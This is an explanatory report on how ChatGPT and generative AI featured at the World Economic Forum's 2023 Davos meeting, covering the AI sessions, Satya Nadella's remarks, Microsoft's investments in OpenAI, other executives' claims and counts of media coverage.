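# ChatGPT and generative AI at the World Economic Forum's 2023 meeting in Davos

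## What was the 2023 Davos meeting, and how did ChatGPT come to feature in it?

The World Economic Forum is a Swiss-based organisation that brings together politicians, company heads, academics, campaigners and religious leaders. Klaus Schwab founded it and was still its executive chairman in 2023. Its best-known event is the invitation-only Annual Meeting, normally held each January in Davos, a resort in the Swiss Alps. The 53rd Annual Meeting ran from 16 to 20 January 2023 under the theme "Cooperation in a Fragmented World". Less than seven weeks before it opened, the San Francisco company OpenAI had released ChatGPT, a program that answers typed questions in fluent prose. The Forum had planned the week around war, prices, energy and climate, and ChatGPT came up mostly in conversation.

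### The Forum and its meeting

Company executives are the largest group at Davos. In its 10 January announcement, *Cooperation in a Fragmented World* (2023), the World Economic Forum said it expected more than 2,700 participants from 130 countries, including over 1,500 business leaders, a record for the meeting. The political guests included German chancellor Olaf Scholz, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen and UN secretary-general António Guterres. More than 125 academics and heads of universities and think tanks were also due to attend, as were trade unionists and climate activists.

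The World Economic Forum announced beforehand that 52 heads of state or government would attend. It counted 47 "heads of state" in its closing release, *Speed, Cooperation and Resilience Can Mend a Fragmented World* (2023). The drop may come from this narrower wording as much as from absences. The Forum also reported more than 480 sessions.

A typical session is a 45-minute panel in the Congress Centre or a building nearby, and at busy times eight or more run at once. Under the rules in the World Economic Forum's *Annual Meeting Preliminary Programme*, reporters may cover some sessions freely, and the Forum streams many of these live. The others fall under the Chatham House Rule, so participants may use what they hear, including any remarks by executives about ChatGPT, but may not reveal who said it without the speaker's agreement.

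Alongside this official programme, companies, media outlets and others hold side events in the town that the Forum does not run. Many take place in shopfronts that companies rent on the Promenade, the main street. On the afternoon of 19 January, for example, the media company GZERO Media and Microsoft jointly produced a livestream on the risks and rewards of AI, GZERO Media's *Live From Davos 2023* (2023). The participants included the technology writer Azeem Azhar, who had moderated one of the Forum's own AI panels two days earlier. Because some people take part in both, a remark "at Davos" may come from the official programme or a side event, and news reports do not always make clear which.

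### What ChatGPT was

Generative AI is software that produces new content (text, pictures, computer code) in response to a user's typed request, or prompt. Most of the AI that companies had used until then sorted or predicted things, such as by flagging suspicious card payments or ranking search results. By the time of the meeting, image generators such as Dall-E and Stable Diffusion could turn a written description into a picture, while ChatGPT responded with text.

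ChatGPT is built on a large language model. Engineers train such a model by running huge amounts of text through a program with billions of adjustable numbers and having it repeatedly predict the next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word). After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the numbers to make the correct continuation slightly more probable. To write, the finished model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment, picks one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Given the words "The capital of France is", a well-trained model puts nearly all of its probability on "Paris". Nothing in the procedure checks whether a sentence is true, so such models can produce false statements that sound as assured as correct ones.

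A model trained only in this way continues text but does not reliably answer questions. OpenAI therefore had people write sample answers and rank the model's own attempts, then trained the model further to give answers more like those they had ranked highly. As a result, people with no technical knowledge could talk to it.

OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public for free on 30 November 2022. Five days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that it had passed a million users. According to Axios' *ChatGPT is the talk of Davos* (2023), published on 19 January, such tools had been in development for years, but the speed at which they had matured shocked even the technology experts at the meeting. Reporters still had to explain what the product was. Hit 96.7's *Davos 2023* (2023), a news story reprinted by a radio station in the United Arab Emirates, compared it to both a search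 engine and an aspiring novelist.

### What the Forum had planned

The Forum did not mention AI in its announcement of 10 January, six days before the meeting opened, although ChatGPT was already in wide use. It named five areas: the environment and energy supply; trade and investment; "frontier technologies and industry resilience"; work, training and health; and cooperation between states. AI presumably belonged under the third, but the organisers gave no sign that they expected it to stand out.

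They did single out the metaverse, the idea of shared virtual worlds that people enter through a headset or a screen. The Forum had built a prototype, the Global Collaboration Village, with Accenture and Microsoft as partners, and meant it to become a permanent place for international meetings. In Davos, one delegate per organisation could book half an hour in virtual reality, appearing as an avatar that the Forum made from the photograph and job title in their conference profile. One group met in a virtual underwater setting to discuss seafood waste. More than 500 people took part, according to the World Economic Forum's *Annual Report 2022-2023* (2023). That was fewer than one in five of those attending the meeting.

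The World Economic Forum's *Davos 2023* (2023), an overview of technology at the meeting, follows the same order of priorities. It opens with the metaverse as one of Oxford's words of the year. AI appears further down, in panel summaries and a link to an article on Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the text never mentions ChatGPT. It does cite a December 2022 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, which found that companies' adoption of AI had levelled off after doubling since 2017. McKinsey had collected the responses before ChatGPT came out. Such evidence gave conference planners in late 2022 some reason to treat AI as one steady subject among many.

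In its closing release, the World Economic Forum wrote that a "golden age of artificial intelligence" was under way, but only in a short paragraph about the metaverse village. It also announced a centre in Austin, Texas, to promote the responsible use of new technologies, including AI, blockchain, virtual reality and quantum computing. The Forum's annual report, published that September, doesn't mention AI in its passage on Davos, but a few paragraphs later it includes generative AI among the trends that participants discussed at a Forum summit in May.

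### The AI sessions

AI nonetheless had a place on the programme, and generative AI had a panel to itself. The preliminary programme is undated, but the organisers seem to have compiled it in the second half of December 2022, with "Generative AI" already included. It lists a press conference on the "recent achievement of energy gain" in nuclear fusion, which the US government announced on 13 December, and in another entry the Forum asks participants to come back in January to reserve a slot in the metaverse village. It is harder to tell whether ChatGPT prompted the panel, because image generators had been attracting attention since the summer and the Forum's description refers to "new text, images and videos" without naming a product.

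These were the sessions with AI in their titles, together with Nadella's:

| Date | Session | Speakers on the Forum's list |
|---|---|---|
| 17 January | Generative AI | Refik Anadol (media artist), Jean-Noël Barrot (French minister for digital affairs), Hiroaki Kitano (Sony), Priya Lakhani (Century Tech); moderator Azeem Azhar |
| 18 January | Investing in AI, with Care | Jim Breyer (Breyer Capital), Hanzade Dogan (Hepsiburada), Thomas Siebel (C3.ai), Lauren Woodman (DataKind); moderator Ina Fried (Axios) |
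| 18 January | A Conversation with Satya Nadella | Satya Nadella (Microsoft); moderator Klaus Schwab |
| 18 January | AI for Climate Adaptation | Vilas Dhar (Patrick J. McGovern Foundation), Espen Barth Eide (Norwegian climate minister), Takayuki Morita (NEC), Ponsi Trivisvavet (Inari); moderator Jennifer Schenker (The Innovator) |
| 19 January | How AI Fights Wildfires | None |
| 19 January | AI for Mental Health | Jo Aggarwal (Wysa); moderator John Dutton (World Economic Forum) |
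| 20 January | AI and White Collar Jobs | Erik Brynjolfsson (Stanford), Mihir Shukla (Automation Anywhere), Martin Sorrell (S4Capital), Lauren Woodman (DataKind); moderator Ina Fried (Axios) |

The panel with Barrot and Sony's chief technology officer is the one on generative AI. *agenda davos* (2023), a session schedule on the French news site Mediapart, also lists it under 17 January. The Forum asked the speakers how the new systems would shift the debate over "augmentation versus automation", or whether machines help workers or replace them. The panel ran for 45 minutes in the smaller Kurpark building, at the same time as seven other sessions, including one on the war in Ukraine and one on nuclear confrontation. None of the listed speakers came from a company building a leading language model. Anadol, who makes art with machine learning, saw "a lot of room for creativity and fear".

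The organisers first scheduled Nadella's session for the morning of Thursday 19 January, and described it only by his name and job title. According to a photograph caption in the Forum's daily round-up, *The story of day three at Davos 2023* (Markovitz and Di Caro, 2023), it took place a day earlier. Nadella spent much of the half-hour talking about AI, which the listing had not mentioned.

Several of the other sessions had little to do with ChatGPT. The wildfire briefing grew out of a Forum pilot project that used the older, predictive kind of AI. According to the World Economic Forum's *successful pilot shows how artificial intelligence can fight wildfires* (2023), the project improved fire forecasts by combining weather data with data that do not change from day to day. The climate panel also dealt with forecasting fires, threats to businesses and migration. "Investing in AI, with Care"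 covered measures investors could use to steer money towards trustworthy systems, and was part of an existing Forum initiative. The mental health session was a short briefing by a start-up whose chatbot leads users through techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy. The jobs panel came closest to the talk in the corridors. In the session description, the World Economic Forum's *AI and White Collar Jobs* (2023), the organisers wrote that machines could now automate complex mental tasks and "creative production", and asked whether people were overstating the consequences.

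Seven sessions out of 480 is about one and a half per cent. Twice as many would still have been less than three per cent, and only one session in the table has generative AI in its title. The metaverse, by comparison, had at least two panels as well as the village. Meta sent its chief product officer, Chris Cox, to speak at one of the panels.

Session titles are a crude measure, though, because some of the more than 100 technology sessions the Forum counted included AI in their brief without advertising it. A panel on 19 January about technology and the balance of power, with Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, covered AI, quantum computing and biotechnology. Titles also reflect only what the organisers expected people to want. By the Thursday of that week, Axios found that "everyone wants to talk about" generative AI, both on panels and in side conversations, as they had at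 a technology conference in Munich the week before. Kay Firth-Butterfield, then the Forum's head of AI, called the meeting the "best Davos yet" afterwards on EqualAI's podcast *Davos in Review*. The podcast's hosts put generative AI and ChatGPT among the meeting's hottest topics.

OpenAI had no speaker in any of the sessions in the table. Altman first appeared at Davos in January 2024, "to rock star crowds", according to an Associated Press story carried by Central Maine. The Forum had made "Artificial Intelligence as a Driving Force for the Economy and Society" a key theme of that year's meeting, and it named Altman in the headline of its round-up of quotations about AI, *From Sam Altman to António Guterres* (Whiting, 2024).

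## What did Satya Nadella say about AI and OpenAI, and what was Microsoft selling?

Satya Nadella discussed AI in two public interviews in Davos, with Matt Murray, an editor at the Wall Street Journal, on Tuesday 17 January and with Klaus Schwab the following afternoon. He told both that AI was the start of a change as large as the mobile phone or cloud computing. Microsoft had just put OpenAI's models on general sale, and it was days from announcing a new investment in OpenAI that the two companies had been negotiating since the summer.

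### Three routes to market

Reporters described the Murray interview as a Wall Street Journal panel at the Forum, without saying whether it was part of the official programme. In it, Nadella explained how Microsoft would make money from OpenAI's technology. Thurrott's *Welcome to the AI Era* quotes his answer at length. Azure, Microsoft's business renting out computing power over the internet, would become the place to train large models. Microsoft would also sell access to finished models through an API, a connection that lets one program use another, so other companies could build services on them. It already did this through Azure OpenAI Service and was going to add ChatGPT. Finally, Microsoft would put the same abilities into its own software, in "every product".

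The last of these routes made headlines, including the Journal's *Microsoft Plans to Build OpenAI, ChatGPT Features Into All Products* (Schechner, 2023). It was also the vaguest, since Nadella gave no specific examples and did not mention Xbox, as Sinclair pointed out in *Microsoft plans to add AI capabilities into every product*. The other two depended less on the success of any one product, because Microsoft would earn money from any successful AI application that ran on Azure.

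Nadella was more open about AI's drawbacks than he needed to be to sell it. Sudhaman (2023) reported in PRovoke Media that Nadella called the pace of change "unforgiving" because people would have to unlearn what they knew, and that he expected experts in the previous kind of AI to find this hardest. He accepted that office workers might lose their jobs and said that countries now understood better how far social cohesion depends on work. In response, he argued for growth, saying that productivity was poor, that AI could improve it, and that society should "create that economic surplus and then talk about how to distribute it".

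Nadella expected AI to raise wages in low-paid jobs, Sinclair reported, but his example was software developers who use AI to write snippets of code. Developers are mostly well paid, so this example is weak evidence of how AI would affect other workers' wages.

### The copilot and the farmer

Talking with Schwab, Nadella described technology using the S-curve, a graph that rises slowly at first, then steeply, then levels off as a technology matures. He said older software was near the top of one curve and companies now had to get results from it. Unilever, for example, simulated its factories on a computer to save energy and water. He put AI at the bottom of a new curve and admitted, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript, that a month earlier he had not expected to talk about it so much in Davos.

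Schwab said people feared that AI would dehumanise them. Nadella replied that AI could be a copilot, assisting a person who stays in charge. On New Year's Day he had seen a tweet by the AI developer Andrej Karpathy saying that GitHub Copilot, a Microsoft tool that suggests code as a programmer types, now produced 80% of his code. "He's still the pilot," Nadella said of Karpathy, whom he introduced as a former leader of Tesla's Autopilot group. Karpathy also co-founded OpenAI, as Fortune (2026) notes, so he was a less independent witness than the audience may have supposed.

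Nadella's second story was about a demo he had watched on a visit to India at the start of January. A farmer, speaking a local language, asked about a government programme. Software translated the request, and a bot told the farmer to apply through a website. The farmer refused and told the bot to submit the application, which it did. A developer had built the system by combining an OpenAI model with Indian government documents, speech recognition and a public translation system.

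Nadella took this as a sign of how fast AI would spread. He said that parts of the world were still waiting for the industrial revolution after 250 years, while the internet had taken perhaps 30 years, mobile phones and the cloud 15, and AI was now taking "months". The comparison is uneven, because the earlier figures are rough times for a technology to reach most people, while the last is the time one developer took to build one demonstration. The demonstration does show that a developer in India could build on a Californian model almost at once, without training one.

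Nadella gave Microsoft much of the credit for the models themselves. He told Schwab that Microsoft had begun building a supercomputer in Azure for OpenAI about two and a half years earlier. He had explained to Murray why ordinary cloud machines were unsuitable. Most cloud customers run many separate jobs, but training a large model is a single job spread over thousands of processors. The processors must keep exchanging results, so one slow connection can delay the rest. Microsoft had therefore redesigned storage, processors and network together. The resulting models showed "emergent capability", meaning abilities that appear in larger models but not in smaller ones. Nadella added that he did not expect the current design to be the last.

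Nadella said that developers should consider AI safety "right at the design time", and that Microsoft had done so in the services it launched that week. According to Microsoft's launch post, businesses had to apply for access and explain their intended use, and filters checked their requests and the model's answers for abusive, hateful or offensive content. Neither measure would stop a model from giving a farmer false information about a government programme.

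### What the Forum put in its press release

According to the headline of the Forum's press release on the conversation, *Satya Nadella Says AI Golden Age Is Here* (World Economic Forum, 2023), Nadella also called this "good for humanity". Neither "golden age" nor "good for humanity" is in the transcript. Speech-recognition software produced the transcript, and the Forum advises readers to check it against the audio, so the recording is the final authority on what he said. But such software is more likely to garble a phrase than to omit two, and both are also missing from an edited version by a Forum writer, Tobin (2024), in *Davos 23*. In the release, "golden age" is a paraphrase, and "good for humanity" appears only in the headline. The Forum's press office probably supplied both phrases.

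Other details changed too:

| Subject | Transcript | Press release |
|---|---|---|
| Karpathy | Copilot generates 80% of his code | A coder "improved their productivity by 80%" |
| The Indian farmer | A demo that Nadella watched | A farmer "was able to use" GPT to reach a programme |
| Quantum computing | "Still a ways away" | Microsoft "will achieve quantum supremacy" |
| Microsoft to become carbon-negative | By 2030, in Schwab's question | By 2050, as a quotation from Nadella |

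The two 80% figures measure different things. If typing code were a programmer's whole job and Copilot did 80% of it instantly, the job would take a fifth as long and productivity would rise by 400%. But Thomas Dohmke, GitHub's chief executive at the time, said in Freethink's *GitHub CEO says Copilot will write 80% of code "sooner than later"* that programmers write code for two to four hours a day. In an eight-hour day with three hours of coding, cutting the coding time by 80% saves 2.4 hours, so the same work takes 5.6 hours and productivity rises by about 43%. The gain is 67% with four hours of coding and 25% with two. The real gains would be smaller, because someone has to check and correct what Copilot writes. Dohmke also described 80% as a level that Copilot had yet to reach, which suggests that Karpathy was an unusual user.

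Nadella's wording had made both mistakes easier to make. He said that Karpathy had "80% leverage", which sounds like a measure of output, and he described the demo as making a difference to a villager's life. A day before the press release, Sudhaman had written that rural communities in India were using ChatGPT.

### Microsoft's January

Microsoft introduced Azure OpenAI Service in November 2021 and declared it generally available during the week of Davos, although businesses still had to apply. They could use GPT-3.5 for text, Codex for code and DALL-E 2 for images. Nadella promised in a tweet on 16 January that ChatGPT would be added "soon", according to *Microsoft Launches Azure OpenAI* (Mackie, 2023). The service had customers before ChatGPT was widely known. The consultancy KPMG used it to find tax payments in companies' records, and the software firm Moveworks used it to draft help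 articles. These examples come from testimonials chosen by Microsoft. A third testimonial, from the broadcaster Al Jazeera, was mostly about what the service might do.

On 18 January, the day of the Schwab conversation, Microsoft announced that it would cut 10,000 jobs, just under 5% of its workforce, by the end of March. In his memo to staff, *Focusing on our short- and long-term opportunity*, Nadella (2023) wrote that the next wave of computing "is being born with advances in AI" and that the industry was "unforgiving" to anyone who failed to adapt. He told staff it was "showtime", a word he also used with Schwab. Microsoft set aside $1.2 billion to pay severance, change its hardware range and give up office space.

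Microsoft attributed the 10,000 job cuts to "macroeconomic conditions and changing customer priorities" in a regulatory filing, as O'Brien (2023) reported for the Associated Press. The company had hired about 75,000 people since 2019, according to a news report carried by Michigan Public (2023). The cuts are not evidence that AI had replaced these workers. The memo shows that Nadella was moving money and staff towards areas he expected to grow, and AI is the only new technology he names in it. When Schwab asked about layoffs in the industry, Nadella said that demand was returning to normal and that technology companies would also have to "do more with less". He does not mention Microsoft's own cuts in the transcript.

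The following Monday, 23 January, Microsoft (2023) announced a "multiyear, multibillion dollar investment" in OpenAI. Azure would be OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, and Microsoft would use OpenAI's models across its consumer and business products. These terms matched two of the three routes Nadella had described to Murray. Microsoft did not give the amount, although Windows Central's *AI tools will be built into all Microsoft products* had already mentioned reports of $10 billion. Microsoft also disclosed that it had invested in 2021 as well as in 2019. Nadella's audience in Davos could have known about the $1 billion invested in 2019, but not about the further $2 billion that Microsoft had agreed to in March 2021.

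### What the court records add

Much more about Microsoft's dealings with OpenAI came out in 2026, through a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, accused the company of betraying its non-profit mission and Microsoft of helping it. Quartz (2026) lists Microsoft's investments in OpenAI as $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023. The technology news site GeekWire reviewed more than 200 documents and found that in mid-January 2023, around the time of Davos, Nadella texted Sam Altman that "sooner is best" for ChatGPT to start charging.

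That same month Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sent its board a memo on the new deal. Microsoft's total investment of $13 billion had a "target redemption amount" of $92 billion. OpenAI was then a capped-profit company, so investors could receive up to a fixed sum and any further profit was to go to the non-profit. Microsoft's cap would grow by 20% a year from 2025, enough to double in four years. Luciano-Adams (2026) reports in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* that Microsoft also gained exclusive rights to commercialise OpenAI's technology and could place 20 of its own engineers there. When Musk's lawyer called the return "not bad", Nadella answered that it could equally have been zero or negative.

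Nadella had a commercial interest in the AI he promoted that week. Both of his main anecdotes featured technology from Microsoft or OpenAI, and he advised people not to "bet against" something on which he was about to stake $10 billion. But he had believed in the technology before it became fashionable. He and his chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had settled on large language models by 2019, against the advice of Bill Gates, who wanted Microsoft to build its own AI. In an April 2022 email, months before ChatGPT's release, Nadella worried that Microsoft would become the next IBM and OpenAI the next Microsoft, GeekWire reported from the trial. IBM had let Microsoft supply the operating system for its personal computer, and Microsoft made the larger fortune. The investment in OpenAI shows that Nadella believed what he said, but it doesn't show that he was right about wages or growth, and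 he offered very little evidence on either in Davos.

### How the claims turned out

Nadella's plan for Microsoft's products was the prediction most likely to come true, because he could order the company to carry it out. By December 2023 Microsoft was adding AI to Excel and other widely used programs, and was on its way to putting it "almost everywhere", in the words of an NPR piece on Michigan Public (2023). Nadella told NPR that people would remember 2023 as the year they started using AI.

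The timescale of "months" was also accurate for ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users within two months. At the end of January 2023, Altman told Nadella that OpenAI was at its limit of 6 million users a day and had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up. These figures reflect curiosity and demand, but they don't show how many farmers got help from a government office.

In October 2025 Karpathy said that AI agents, which carry out whole programming tasks from an instruction, "just don't work". That November he still did about 80% of his coding by hand and left 20% to agents, and by December the proportions had reversed, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. The 80% in his tweet three years earlier probably described a different way of working, in which Copilot finished lines he had begun, so he could get most of his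 text from it and still be writing the program himself. The copilot metaphor fitted that tool well, but it is less apt when the programmer describes the job and the software does most of it.

### Microsoft and OpenAI since then

The exclusive arrangement of January 2023 did not last. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft exchanged its capped return for about 27% of the new for-profit company, a stake then worth about $135 billion (Microsoft, 2025). OpenAI promised to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power. Six months later, Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models, which runs until 2032, became non-exclusive, and OpenAI became free to sell all its products through any cloud company (Microsoft, 2026). OpenAI's new products still usually go to Azure first. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft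 a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a limit that The Information put at $38 billion.

Microsoft lost exclusivity, but OpenAI became a very large customer. Microsoft took in $24.1 billion from OpenAI in the year to June 2026 (Prior, 2026, *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*), and OpenAI owed it another $6.0 billion in unpaid bills at the end of that period.

Microsoft may already have counted some of those bills in the $24.1 billion. Corden (2026) suggests in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* that selling computing power to OpenAI has probably earned Microsoft more than putting AI into every product.

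Microsoft does not publish its profit margin on this business, however, so the revenue does not show how much profit it makes. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that the company's spending related to OpenAI, including data centres, would pass $100 billion by June 2026, as GeekWire reported. The revenue is still growing. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion, about 11% of its revenue, in the three months to the end of September 2026. That was more than Microsoft made from either Xbox or search and advertising.

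## How excited were other executives, and did AI really dominate the week?

Most of the executives reporters quoted about ChatGPT in Davos were enthusiastic, and most ran businesses that would gain if they were right. ChatGPT was the most discussed technology there, but the economy, the war in Ukraine and American subsidies took up more of the agenda and the news coverage.

### What the executives said, and what they sold

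Matthew Prince runs Cloudflare, which protects websites from attack and sells other cloud services. In a Reuters report on the South African site BusinessLIVE (2023), he compared generative AI to a junior programmer and called it a "really good thought partner". Cloudflare was already using it to write code on Workers, a platform where customers run their own programs. It was also exploring whether AI could answer questions from users of its free plan more quickly. Prince had an interest in both uses, because cheaper programming means more programs to host and free users cost money to support. But he was describing his own company's work, and his comparison to a junior programmer was modest.

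Alex Karp's company, Palantir, sells software that helps governments visualise an army's movements and businesses vet their suppliers. Karp told Reuters that AI able to produce results autonomously was "basically obviously useful for war", though he named no particular military task. He also said that the country advancing fastest would "define the law of the land". Armed forces are natural customers for Palantir, and a government that thinks it is in a race is likely to buy sooner. Karp may have meant power more than legislation. If he meant legislation, Europe is a counterexample, because the EU reached a political deal on the first comprehensive AI rules in December 2023 (Chan and Keaten, 2024, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's board was 'sort of just neglected'*), although the best-known models were American.

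Jeff Maggioncalda, who ran the online course provider Coursera, was the most enthusiastic user. He had ChatGPT write emails, and speeches "in a friendly, upbeat, authoritative tone with mixed cadence", according to CNN's *Davos CEOs are using ChatGPT to write work emails* (2023). He also consulted it on strategy, including how Coursera should use tools like ChatGPT. He warned that anyone who did without it would "shortly be at a severe disadvantage". That view suited his business, since Coursera sells training and he planned to add generative AI to it that year. He also worried about cheating and accuracy, and thought people might become less agile thinkers if they wrote less.

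Maggioncalda felt that he had become much more productive, but he offered no measurement. Christian Lanng of Tradeshift, a supply-chain software company, did not offer one either. He told CNN that nobody had noticed which of his emails ChatGPT had written. Lanng had also tried it on accounting work that Tradeshift paid an expensive outside firm to do. Reuters reported a more substantial example from CarMax, an American used-car dealer, which had used Microsoft and OpenAI's technology to produce thousands of summaries of customer reviews.

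Julie Sweet, the head of the consultancy Accenture, was pleased for a different reason. She told a panel that companies had doubted they needed clean data, and that ChatGPT "reminds everyone you have to get the data right", as Heather Wright reported from the World Economic Forum for the New Zealand site iStart. She had a point, because a model trained on public text has no information about one company's customers, so the company has to connect it to its own records. If those records list the same customer under three spellings, the model may report three customers. But companies also hire Accenture to tidy up their records. Murray (2023) mentioned in Fortune's newsletter that the firm published research that week praising "reinventors", companies that continually remake themselves through technology.

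On the same panel, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said that large language models would become standard because they lower the cost of AI. A company can adapt one general model to many tasks instead of training a separate one for each. BusinessWorld (2023) reported that Krishna gave Google more credit for this than OpenAI and said that IBM already used such models in most of its applications.

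Jim Breyer made the boldest commercial forecast. "I believe the largest commercial application of AI will be precision medicine. Hard stop," he said on a panel, Axios reported. Precision medicine means tailoring tests and treatment to each patient, for example based on their genes. Breyer had invested in a dozen companies applying AI to health care, including early detection of breast and prostate cancer. The investments show that he meant it, but they also gave him a reason to persuade other investors. He was talking about AI in general, and much of what he had backed had little to do with chatbots.

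A few executives were less enthusiastic. Rima Qureshi, chief strategy officer of the telecoms company Verizon, called ChatGPT "the beginning of something" but expected a "hype cycle" before the real applications came, according to Business Insider's *'Transformative, fascinating'* (2023). Becky Frankiewicz of the recruitment company ManpowerGroup was trying ChatGPT on job descriptions and thought the technology was still developing.

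### Crypto, cocoa and headsets

Delegates also talked about ChatBCG, a bot that made presentation slides and whose name was a play on Boston Consulting Group. Its makers wrote on their website that demand was too high to keep it running.

AI was much less visible on the Promenade. When the Forum last met, in May 2022, cryptocurrency companies had filled the shopfronts. The market then crashed, and FTX, one of the largest exchanges, collapsed that November. By January "just a handful" of crypto companies remained on the street, according to a Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail (2023), and their executives had swapped hoodies for blazers.

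The retreat was only partial, however. The Washington Post's *Crypto is back* (2023) found that Circle, which issues a digital currency tied to the dollar, had doubled its spending in Davos and taken two shopfronts. A "Blockchain Hub" planned more than 50 events in four days, including a whisky tasting. The Forum had scheduled seven official sessions on blockchain, the record-keeping technology behind cryptocurrencies, up from two in 2022.

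Other tenants were more conspicuous than the crypto companies. Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, had three shopfronts, the most of any company. Mike Kelly, a public relations adviser who spent the week there, thought the pavilions of CNBC, Reuters and the Wall Street Journal dominated the street, as he describes in *Reflections from Davos* (Kelly, 2023). India had a whole block, with a large billboard of its prime minister, Narendra Modi.

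Meta demonstrated its Quest virtual-reality headsets at Meta House, its pop-up headquarters in Davos. In *Meta at World Economic Forum 2023* (Gifford, 2023), a Meta vice-president listed what she had taken from her conversations that week, with "Everyone is talking about the metaverse" first and AI second. Meta had renamed itself after the metaverse, so her order is weak evidence of what other people were discussing. She also mentioned that Meta had shown its own research on generative AI, including a tool that makes scenes from text and sketches.

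A year later, there was a building for AI in Davos. Cyber Valley's *AI House Davos* announced its launch for January 2024 and named the AI investment company Merantix and the AI centre of the university ETH Zurich as the initiators, and Hewlett Packard Enterprise as one of the partners. Chan and Keaten wrote that by then the letters "AI" were all along the Promenade. In a Washington Post report republished by IOL, Dante Disparte of Circle called the street "a focus group for the next emerging tech wave".

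In 2023 the Promenade's shopfronts were a dated guide to executives' interests, because companies book and fit them out months ahead and ChatGPT was only seven weeks old. The Harvard economist Jason Furman compared crypto's presence to a magazine advertisement for a booming property market, paid for six months earlier and wrong by the time it appeared. A crowded street also doesn't show that delegates care about what is advertised there. In May 2022, when crypto's display was at its largest, Axios' *Crypto companies buy attention in Davos* (2022) reported that business leaders there were thinking about falling growth, and that Davos advertising tends to come from groups that feel left out of the official programme. The Promenade is therefore poor evidence for or against AI having dominated the week, because it shows who had money to spend on attention the previous summer or autumn.

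### The talk of the town

Reuters opened its report of 17 January by saying that business leaders "can't stop talking about" ChatGPT. Axios called it "the talk of Davos" in a headline, but the article's first sentence limited this to "the tech conversation". The Axios reporter had moderated a panel on AI the day before and was about to moderate another, and so would have met many people who wanted to discuss AI.

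The news agency AFP went further. Its closing summary, *From tanks to subsidies* (Estienne, 2023), counted a dozen public sessions on AI and claimed that "nothing was talked about more than ChatGPT". Yet the summary covers ChatGPT last of its five topics, after tanks for Ukraine, clean-energy subsidies, an attack on oil companies by the UN secretary-general and Greta Thunberg's return. That order is compatible with the claim if people chatted most about ChatGPT but had come to Davos to argue over the other four topics.

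At the end of the week, Reuters listed its takeaways from the World Economic Forum, starting with the economy, Ukraine, trade and climate. The fifth item, on technology, covered AI along with the industry's layoffs and customers' doubts about their cloud bills.

John Stackhouse of the Royal Bank of Canada, on his seventh visit, listed twelve themes in *The MehMeh-conomy & Matterhorn-sized risks* (2023). His "hottest topic" was the US Inflation Reduction Act, with about $370 billion for clean energy, which European governments feared would lure away their industry. He called generative AI and ChatGPT "star attractions", but discussed them in his twelfth and last theme. He also noted that a session on soil health was one of the quickest to fill up.

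Chief executives talking among themselves had wider concerns too. Over dinner on 19 January, Fortune asked 60 of them about the main risks and opportunities of the coming decade. *Davos forces CEOs to step back and take a broader view* (Meyer and Murray, 2023) lists technological change among the top topics, with inequality and climate. The short article mentions AI by name only as a danger if companies use it irresponsibly. A question about the next ten years probably favours slow problems over a new product, so the answers are weaker evidence of what the guests had discussed that afternoon.

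Claims about what "everyone" was discussing also deserve suspicion, because people who work in technology remember the conversations about technology. The non-profit DataKind (2023), whose chief executive spoke on two of the AI panels, recalled that every conversation had been about blockchain two years earlier and crypto the year before, and "Now it's AI". But the Forum's January 2021 meeting was virtual, and Axios had found delegates largely uninterested in crypto in 2022.

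### Counting the coverage

Two companies measured the press coverage, and neither put AI on top.

Commetric analysed 1,248 English-language articles published over 30 days. The global economy was the most discussed topic, while generative AI had replaced crypto as "the hot tech topic". Commetric ranked Microsoft as the most influential company and attributed this to Microsoft's announcement that ChatGPT was coming to its platforms. The firm's influence score combines the number of mentions, their relevance to the topic and the amount of coverage in prominent outlets, so a company can outrank another that is mentioned more often.

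Microsoft's first place does not by itself show that AI dominated the week. The score as Commetric describes it does not separate good news from bad, and Microsoft announced 10,000 job cuts that same week. The top company's business may also differ from the main topics of the meeting. In Commetric's analysis of the 2022 meeting, the most influential company was the drug maker Pfizer, but the main topics were Ukraine, sustainability and the economy. The most influential corporate spokesperson in 2023 was Bob Moritz, chairman of the accountancy firm PwC, who discussed a survey in which 73% of chief executives expected global growth to decline.

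The other count, Cision's *World Economic Forum 2023* (2023), measures reach, roughly the total audience that might have seen each item, across social and traditional media. Cision lists the leading stories for each of the five days, and none is about AI. The stories for 18 January, when Nadella spoke to Schwab, were Volodymyr Zelenskyy's appeal for aid, rich people's calls for wealth taxes and a right-wing outlet's confrontation with Pfizer's chief executive. Microsoft came second among companies, with a reach of 302 million, behind Facebook with 438 million. Zelenskyy led the top ten speakers with 518 million, and no company executive made that list.

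If a hundred newspapers print the same agency story, reach counts all their audiences, whether or not anyone reads it. A tweet by Elon Musk calling the Forum an "unelected world government" can easily score higher than a careful article on language models. Cision's list is therefore a guide to what the outside world saw of Davos, and many of its leading items are attacks on the meeting itself. Commetric's sample is closer to what business reporters thought important, but it covers only English-language articles, and its 30-day window includes articles from well outside the five days of the meeting. Neither method measures what attendees discussed in private.

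Both firms sell media analysis to public relations departments, and Commetric ends its article by offering a free consultation. They therefore have a motive to produce neat rankings, but no obvious motive to play down AI. Their agreement with Reuters, AFP and Stackhouse is good evidence that AI led the technology news but came well behind the economy and the war.

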